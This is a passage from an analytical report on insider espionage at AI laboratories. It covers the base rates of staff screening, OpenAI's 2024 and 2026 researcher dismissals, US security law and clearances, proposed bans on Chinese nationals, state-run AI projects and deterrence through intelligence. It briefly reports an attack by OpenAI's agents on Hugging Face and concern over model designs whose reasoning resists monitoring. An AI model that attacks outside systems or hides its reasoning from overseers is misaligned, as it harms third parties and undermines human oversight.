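0.9 × 5 + 0.05 × 4,995 ≈ 4.5 + 249.8 ≈ 254 people,

of whom 4.5, or 1.8 percent, are sources. If each follow-up takes 40 hours, the 254 inquiries will keep five investigators busy for a year, and about 250 loyal employees will have been under suspicion. No real check is known to be this accurate.

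A second check of the people already flagged helps a great deal, but only if it examines something different. If it is as accurate as the first check and its errors are independent of the first's, about 4 of the 17 people still flagged will be sources. Asking the same question again does not help, because someone flagged for having a brother in Shanghai will be flagged again for the same reason. If the second check wrongly flags half of the people whom the first wrongly flagged, only about 3 percent of those still flagged will be sources.

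| Check | Sources flagged | Others flagged | Share who are sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of all 5,000 | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8% |
| Second, independent check of those flagged | 4.1 | 12 | 24% |
| Third, independent check of those still flagged | 3.6 | 0.6 | 85% |
| One check of 200 key staff, if three are sources | 2.7 | 10 | 22% |
| Rare evidence, such as a hidden company | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |

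More checks also miss more sources if someone must fail all of them to remain under suspicion. After the third check, an average of 1.4 of the five sources have escaped suspicion. If a single failure is enough, repeated checks put more innocent people under suspicion. Over five years of annual repeats of the original check, about 1,130 innocent employees would fail at least once, assuming each year's false alarms are independent.

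Checks limited to certain jobs help if sources are concentrated in those jobs. In the table, the 200 people who know the most important training methods include three of the five sources, which is plausible if a foreign service targets people with access. If the sources were spread evenly across the company, the share would stay at 1.8 percent. Checking only 200 people would still be cheaper, so the laboratory could afford to do it more carefully.

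The check in the last row looks for evidence that is assumed to turn up for 30 percent of sources but only one innocent employee in 10,000. This check does much better than the first, even though it misses most sources. An undeclared company or a large transfer of files to a private account is evidence of this sort, unlike debts or foreign relatives.

### The 2024 dismissals

An employee who wants to warn outsiders about a danger may, like a spy, read documents from other projects, contact people outside the company and use encrypted messages. A security team usually sees these actions before it knows the motive.

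In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. Both had worked on the team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

Aschenbrenner disputes that he leaked anything. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had removed sensitive material before sharing it. He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company had told him that his memo to the board about poor security was a major reason it fired him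 rather than warning him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

Neither side has published the document, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive it was. A planned date can be useful to a competitor, though OpenAI's leaders were publicly making similar predictions around that time. The case shows that a laboratory needs to define what is secret before an employee shares something, because afterwards each side has a reason to describe the document differently.

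### Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak, and that month its security staff asked three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

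OpenAI has given only general reasons for the firings. It told the news agency AFP that the employees had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports. In a longer statement on 9 October, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in public, but did not say what the breach was. It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that.

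The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation. Their individual accounts differ because they had different jobs:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
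- Balesni had helped to write a proposal that companies should not build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, and removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

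Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, who had worked for METR on the Hugging Face investigation and has since joined its staff, denies giving confidential information to The Information. Nobody has publicly suggested that a foreign government was involved.

When OpenAI examined the phones, it found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Greenblatt. Balesni and Korbak say managers cited this as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If half of all researchers use them and every leaker does, finding them only doubles the odds that someone has leaked. But they also prevent an employer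 from confirming that a conversation was innocent, so a company that wants to protect secrets has good reason to insist on channels it can inspect.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have evidence that justifies the dismissals, and that employment law and privacy give it some reason not to share it. He also writes that OpenAI's silence makes it impossible to tell a serious breach from a pretext, and that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers.

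The law offers employees in their position limited help. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some staff of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside researchers or non-profits.

### Auditors and model designs

The researchers feared new model designs that would make AI reasoning harder to monitor. The dispute is hard to settle because explaining this danger to an outsider in any detail means describing the designs, which is the information a competitor would most want.

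One way around this is to let selected outsiders in. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic's staff are supposed to share information with METR, except about "model architectures", which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. Six people add little to the risk of a leak. But the exception covers the subject that alarmed the researchers at OpenAI, so METR might have to judge whether a model can be monitored when it doesn't know how the model is built. OpenAI has run a trial with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, and METR said some of its findings had been redacted by OpenAI.

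Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or to raise safety concerns. If that fear spreads to reporting mistakes, it will weaken security too. An engineer who has said too much to a stranger, or opened a file by accident, may keep quiet about it, and the security team will lose information that no log contains. OpenAI says it will remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. In their letter, the three researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

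## Government protection, rules on foreign nationals and state-run development

Laboratories can question their own engineers, but only governments can check them against intelligence files or read a foreign intelligence officer's messages. Governments can also make security measures compulsory or take over AI development themselves. As of December 2026, the United States mostly offers help that companies may refuse. It has a few laws on protecting AI models and broad powers over exports, but no federal law requires AI developers in general to vet their staff.

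### Help that companies can refuse

FBI field offices have liaison staff who explain to local companies how foreign intelligence services operate, give them defensive briefings and take reports of suspected theft. Much of this depends on the company contacting the FBI. Google referred Linwei Ding to the FBI within days of learning about his presentation in Beijing, while OpenAI did not report the intrusion into its forum. The government can also withhold a warning, as it did with Jensen Huang.

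The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In October 2023 their security chiefs appeared together in California and issued five principles for technology companies, which they later expanded into guidance called *Secure Innovation*. It advises companies to put a senior person in charge of security, look into investors and partners, and screen new staff. These steps are sound advice for a start-up, but a leading laboratory should already be taking them.

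The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with developers against threats including insiders. It also called for a centre where companies could share information about attacks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires several agencies to develop partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October 2026. The agencies may share intelligence on threats, stage mock attacks, help vet staff and improve security at data centres.

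Sharing information helps because each laboratory sees only part of a campaign. If a false recruiter contacts one engineer at each of four laboratories, an agency that hears from all four can warn the rest of the industry. The agency may share less if it learned about the recruiter from a secret source. Harris and Harris complained in 2025 that the laboratories were not getting regular intelligence on threats, and asked for a quick way to declassify what they needed. The companies themselves have asked the president to confront industrial espionage, according to CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises*.

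Help with vetting could be the most useful part of the offer against human intelligence, since an agency could check a candidate's name against secret files. But if the reason for a warning is secret, the company may have to either ignore the warning or reject the candidate without being able to explain why.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that companies cannot protect their unreleased models alone. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that the government must treat the laboratories' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. Supporters of less government involvement reply that firms already have strong reasons to protect themselves, according to War on the Rocks (2025), which itself favours military-grade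 security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the incentives instead discourage strong security. He guessed that a company expects at most a light penalty for bad security but could lose the race if security slows it down. He was speculating about his former managers' motives, but a company certainly doesn't suffer all the harm that a theft does to the rest of the country.

### What the law requires

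California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan that covers, among other things, how they stop insiders and outsiders from stealing or altering unreleased model weights. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A laboratory therefore might not have to tell the state if a foreign service copied its model or learned how the model was trained.

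New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble California's law, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most. Neither law requires background checks. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI does call for checks on staff and contractors who could read or alter unreleased model weights.

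Section 6601 of the American defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the NSA, the electronic intelligence agency, to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. Companies do not have to follow the guidance. The section applies primarily to the government, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

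Section 1513 could affect companies more. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it. According to *CMMC For AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the framework covers source code, model weights and the methods used to develop a system, so it includes training information. The firm expects it to influence security standards in the wider market. GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that a section on the same subject in the draft bill addresses insider threats. How much vetting contractors must do will depend on the Pentagon's rules, and the Pentagon has to weigh costs against benefits when it writes them, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*.

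Such rules for contractors work only on companies that sell to the Pentagon, so they have little effect on a laboratory that the Pentagon avoids. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons.

The main federal AI bills focus on the risks models pose rather than on who works on them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys more than a dozen bills and describes no requirement to vet laboratory staff. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability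 to shut down their systems. Another planned bill would punish employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, but would not require background checks.

A 2025 House bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have required the NSA to study how the government might build AI in a highly secure setting, including how to vet and clear the staff. It would not have required companies to vet or clear their own staff.

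Lau and colleagues report that the 2027 defence bill was still under negotiation on 1 December, and that the argument was mainly about chip exports. The version the House passed in July includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, but the programme covers the Pentagon's own systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Any bill that is not law when the new Congress meets in January must start again.

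| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on laboratory security | Vetting of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Publish a plan for protecting unreleased weights | Not required |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar plan, faster incident reports | Not required |
| Defence act, section 6601 | In force | NSA writes guidance | Companies free to decide |
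| Defence act, section 1513 | In force, Pentagon rules to follow | Contractors follow a security framework | Depends on the rules |
| NSPM-11 | In force | Agencies offer help | Help for willing companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Incident reports, audits, emergency orders | None described |

### What a security clearance would involve

A security clearance is the government's decision that someone may see classified information. Applicants list their past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and debts. Investigators compare the answers with government records and interview people who know the applicant. Automated checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

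A laboratory cannot obtain security clearances for its researchers on its own. It needs a sponsor, normally an agency that wants it to do classified work, and only staff who need access to that work qualify. Officials may generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a training method that OpenAI invents with its own money is a trade secret rather than a state secret, however important it is. By contrast, American law treats nuclear weapons information as secret even when a private citizen works it out, and the government relied on that law in its case against *The Progressive*. Congress would probably have to pass a similar law to bring privately funded AI research into the clearance system.

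Clearances are also normally for citizens only. Foreigners with rare expertise can receive a Limited Access Authorization for particular projects, but they may see only information that the United States would be willing to release to their home country, which for a Chinese citizen is almost nothing. Harris and Harris want to expand this programme greatly because so many of the best researchers come from abroad. They also found that security professionals consider the ordinary clearance process slow and incomplete, since it misses much openly available data.

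A top secret clearance took roughly eight months on average in early 2025. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then by the time a new researcher is cleared to start, a laboratory would need only about half as much computing to get the same result. Temporary clearances shorten the wait for some people.

A clearance requirement would also give employers more legal freedom to reject applicants. The Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination but allows an employer to reject someone who has not met a security requirement under a statute or presidential order. Harris and Harris propose an order that would let laboratories hire and dismiss people based on new background checks. Employees would then need a way to challenge mistakes, which is difficult when the evidence is secret.

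Congress could require vetting at AI laboratories without classifying their work. To move around a private American nuclear power plant without an escort, people must pass a background investigation, a psychological assessment and an FBI criminal records check, even if they never see a classified document. RAND examined seven security regimes, including those for the nuclear and chemical industries, as possible models for AI. It warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms.

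Even the full clearance process can miss skilled spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years while he held a clearance, and passed two lie detector tests during that time.

### When a conversation counts as an export

American export law already covers some conversations between colleagues. If an engineer in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a co-worker who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export, and the company may need a licence first. Showing the co-worker controlled technology on a screen also counts, but sharing published information does not.

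The rule does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. It would not have required a licence for Ding or Alfozan, who were permanent residents, or for Abouammo, a citizen. Nationality is determined by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who was born in China but is now a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

A licence is needed only if the technology is on a control list or the government specifically restricts it. General methods for training language models have mostly stayed off the list. A January 2025 rule would have added the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

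The government can also restrict a single company by letter, without writing a general rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including people inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026), which Homeland Security Newswire republished in part, says Anthropic also cut off access for its own foreign employees.

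The administration was mainly worried that the models could carry out cyberattacks, not about spies among the staff. Anthropic complied but said the concern did not justify the order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026), more than 100 security specialists asked the government to withdraw the order because they thought it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

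The letter still alarmed foreign staff across the industry. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but that companies persuaded them to leave the idea out of an executive order. The government could try the same thing again with a later model. Khawam and Schnabel would prefer a published framework for vetting foreigners by the risk of their access, so that a laboratory and its employees know the rules before they start work. They also warn that an engineer who tests whether a new model can help make a weapon may receive controlled technical information in its answers, even if the model itself needs no licence.

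### Calls to bar Chinese nationals

In January 2026 eleven US senators asked the energy secretary to bar all Chinese citizens from the 17 national laboratories. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reports that about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, received permission to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that nobody could vet so many people, and that Chinese law obliges all of them to help their country's intelligence services. Congress had already restricted access to the nuclear weapons laboratories for citizens of China and several other countries. The senators' letter did not cover companies such as OpenAI.

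Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a similar security argument about AI companies in his testimony to a House committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). He argued that a company's secrets are only as safe as its least trustworthy researcher. He said that many researchers come from China and that Beijing puts immense pressure on its citizens abroad.

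The first point is right and applies to every nationality, but the others are weaker. Mahmood assumed that most researchers with a first degree from China are Chinese citizens, although many may have been naturalized since. He said Chinese law left them "little choice" but to comply, which goes beyond the text of the law and ignores that Beijing has much less power over people in California than over people in China. He also told the committee that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had led Ding to steal, which prosecutors never proved.

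A government can worry about pressure on Chinese engineers without thinking most of them disloyal, because it can protect an engineer in San Francisco but not his parents in Wuhan. If one stolen method were worth $100 million, even a small difference in risk might seem enough reason to exclude Chinese engineers from the most sensitive projects.

Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, of whom 500 are Chinese citizens. Five of the employees are spies, and two of those spies are Chinese citizens. A ban on employing Chinese citizens would remove two spies and 498 people who had done nothing wrong. If each spy has a 30 percent chance of obtaining a particular secret, the chance that at least one does so falls from 83 to 66 percent. The foreign intelligence service could then approach some of the 4,500 people who remain.

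The 498 would also need new jobs. If one in ten joined a Chinese developer, about 50 engineers would bring it years of practice at running large experiments. A spy could hardly have obtained this tacit knowledge through conversation, and the engineers would be free to use much of it.

The United States has made this mistake before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The government held him for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile development. His treatment in the United States gave him little reason to stay, though he may have wanted to return anyway.

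A ban would also discriminate against people who pose no risk. Courts give Congress and the president wide freedom to treat foreigners differently from citizens, so a federal ban on Chinese nationals might survive a legal challenge, but a ban on American citizens of Chinese descent almost certainly would not. Harris and Harris report that former intelligence officers believe Beijing targets people by ethnicity, including American citizens. If so, a ban on Chinese nationals would miss many of those targets, and extending it to citizens of Chinese descent would treat millions of Americans as suspects. Harris and Harris are among the strongest supporters of tighter security, but they say Chinese researchers have been invaluable and propose vetting and clearing foreign staff rather than excluding them all.

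### The China Initiative

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes linked to China, from November 2018 to February 2022. Some of the people prosecuted under it had committed serious crimes, including Xu Yanjun and Shannon You, who were both convicted.

*MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases in 2021, with 148 defendants, 130 of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. That rate makes the programme look weaker than it was, since some defendants were in China, where American police could not arrest them, and others were still awaiting trial. But only 19 of the cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned scientists, such as Charles Lieber, who had not disclosed Chinese funding or jobs.

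Several cases against scientists collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, a year after his arrest, when they concluded that he had not been required to disclose the ties in question. The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, the official responsible, said that he had found no prejudice in the department's decisions but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

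The initiative also affected researchers who were never prosecuted. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), a survey by Yu Xie and colleagues of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and that many were thinking of leaving. In 2024 a team at Stanford estimated that departures of China-born scientists had risen by 75 percent after the initiative began, and that two thirds of those who left went to China.

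Besides the initiative, people left because the pandemic separated families, visas became harder to get, and Chinese universities were offering more money. Most people stayed, however, as the Carnegie follow-up of AI researchers found. A 75 percent increase would raise a departure rate of 2 percent a year to 3.5 percent, and the share who had left after ten years from 18 to 30 percent. The effect on AI companies might be smaller, because they pay far better than universities and their staff rarely apply for government grants. But a ban would be much harsher than the initiative, because it would make people leave their jobs even if they wanted to stay.

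### State-run and state-secured development

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AI that could match or surpass people at all cognitive tasks. Harris and Harris spent a year studying how such a project might work. They say the government could pursue it without nationalising the laboratories, either by contracting with companies or by guarding the data centres and vetting the staff while private researchers did the work.

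In their version, the project would build a new secure data centre, because they think nobody can add this level of security to an existing one. Its staff would give detailed accounts of their families and travels, accept continuous monitoring and hand over their phones for inspection. The government would also slow down China's work by means that the brothers describe mostly in redacted passages. They want security to come first because, they argue, faster American research helps China as much as the United States until the laboratories are secure.

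Harris and Harris acknowledge that security on this scale would slow the researchers. If it made them 20 percent slower for two years, they would end up nearly five months behind where they would otherwise have been. That is more than the four months by which Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones. The project would keep its lead only if the security denied China at least as much progress from stolen secrets as the project lost to the delay, and nobody knows how much stolen secrets are helping China. Harris and Harris want the government to pay for tools that make secure work less cumbersome, which could reduce the delay.

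Merging laboratories into a single national project also changes how much a spy can reach. Suppose five laboratories hold equally valuable and entirely different secrets, and each has a 20 percent chance of employing a well-placed spy. A foreign service then has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one laboratory's secrets, but only a 0.03 percent chance of getting them all. If the five merge and the chance of a spy stays at 20 percent, the service has a 20 percent chance of getting everything, though the average loss is the same. The merger helps only if better security makes a spy less likely, and a national project would attract much more effort from foreign services. In reality the laboratories' secrets overlap, so one good source already reveals much of what the others know, and keeping them apart is less useful than in this example.

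Some critics worry more about who would control the result. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2024 that a single Western project would concentrate power dangerously and that its security benefits were uncertain. Competing companies limit one another, and each can refuse a government request. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons and suffered for it, but a state project's director who refused would risk dismissal. NSPM-11 already requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or change an AI system the military depends on.

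Harris and Harris share this concern and want checks in place before the technology becomes powerful. They suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions, as with some nuclear orders, and giving overseers direct access to researchers instead of relying on what managers tell them. Staff would be required to report problems and legally protected when they did. The project should also be able to stop after a serious breach or if the researchers could not control what they were building. These safeguards would be hard to test, since secrecy would prevent outsiders from seeing whether they worked.

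A national project would alarm other governments. Harris and Harris expect that its power use would make it impossible to hide, and that China would respond by speeding up its own work and sabotaging the project. They answer this concern by arguing that China is already racing and that private laboratories face the same danger of sabotage. But Beijing can now regard OpenAI as a company trying to make money. It would have less reason to see a guarded American government site, built to gain a decisive advantage, as a commercial venture.

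### China's restrictions on its own researchers

Beijing also worries about losing people and secrets. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had made some employees hand in their passports because they knew things that might be trade or state secrets. The report, which Harris and Harris cite, adds that local governments phoned headhunters who had approached DeepSeek's staff and told the headhunters to stop. Investors who wanted to meet the company had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee first. Early that year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people the limits affect.

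Chinese officials have much wider legal powers than American officials. A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to documents and data concerning national security, a term it does not closely define. People who handle state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and usually cannot travel freely until some time after they leave their posts. China also requires licences to export some AI technology, a rule it extended in 2020 to the kind of algorithm that recommends videos on TikTok.

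An American laboratory cannot take an employee's passport. A judge can order a defendant to surrender one, and often does after an arrest, but the government generally cannot bar engineers from travelling just because of what they know. In this respect China's system protects secrets better, because a foreign intelligence officer cannot approach a researcher at a conference abroad if the researcher stays at home.

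The restrictions also keep Chinese researchers out of conversations where they would learn about other people's work, and they make a job at a leading Chinese company less attractive to anyone who wants an international career. If the United States barred Chinese nationals while China kept its own researchers at home, both policies would move talent towards China.

### Whether spying can make rivals safer

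*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, complicates the assumption that a country should stop as much foreign intelligence gathering as it can. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI if it could prevent it. The threatened power could sabotage the rival's training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Because each side knows this, neither should dare to make a sudden bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

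This kind of deterrence requires knowing what the other side is building. Without that knowledge, a state may assume the worst and attack a harmless project, or fail to notice a dangerous one until it is too late. Espionage is the first of the escalating responses that the three describe, before any sabotage. They also suggest more open methods, such as inspections.

The Cold War offers some support for the idea that intelligence about a rival can encourage restraint. In 1961 American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many in Washington had feared, which weakened the case for a crash programme. In the arms control agreements of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of checking compliance. In the early 1980s Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, told London how seriously Moscow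 feared a surprise nuclear attack. His reports helped persuade Western leaders to speak and act more cautiously.

In a counterexample that Gordievsky also knew about, the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming Western attack, such as lights burning late in government buildings. Many officers did not believe in the danger but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them, and their reports made Moscow more afraid.

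Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI projects to make deterrence work. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments might miss a decisive advance or wrongly believe one had happened. Algorithmic insights, unlike missile silos, are not visible from space. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that nobody knows which advance would justify an attack, or whether sabotage would stop it for long. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat of retaliation that both sides understand, whereas AI deterrence would require a state to attack first, on uncertain intelligence, to prevent something that might never happen.

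Even a good source can cause a false alarm. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to a decisive advance. A source reports that it is close 80 percent of the time when this is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false. If the source raises the alarm, the probability that the rival is really close is

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 percent.

Seven alarms in ten would be false. If the source reports nothing unusual, the probability that the rival is near a breakthrough falls to about 1 percent. Intelligence would reassure the government most of the time, but a rare false alarm could lead it to attack a rival that was nowhere near a breakthrough.

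To judge whether a rival is dangerous, a government needs to know the size of the rival's training runs, what its models can do and how it plans to use them. The rival's data mixture and reinforcement-learning recipe aren't needed for that judgement and would mainly help the government catch up. However, an engineer who can supply the first kind of information can often supply the second, and a laboratory that discovers he is a source will not know which kind his handlers wanted. Both governments have reason to collect both kinds. NSPM-11, which also offers American laboratories protection, orders the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness.

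Governments could exchange some of the reassuring information openly. They could announce very large training runs in advance, share the results of dangerous-capability tests or let inspectors count chips at a data centre, all without revealing how to train a model. Each side would still want spies to check whether the other was telling the truth.
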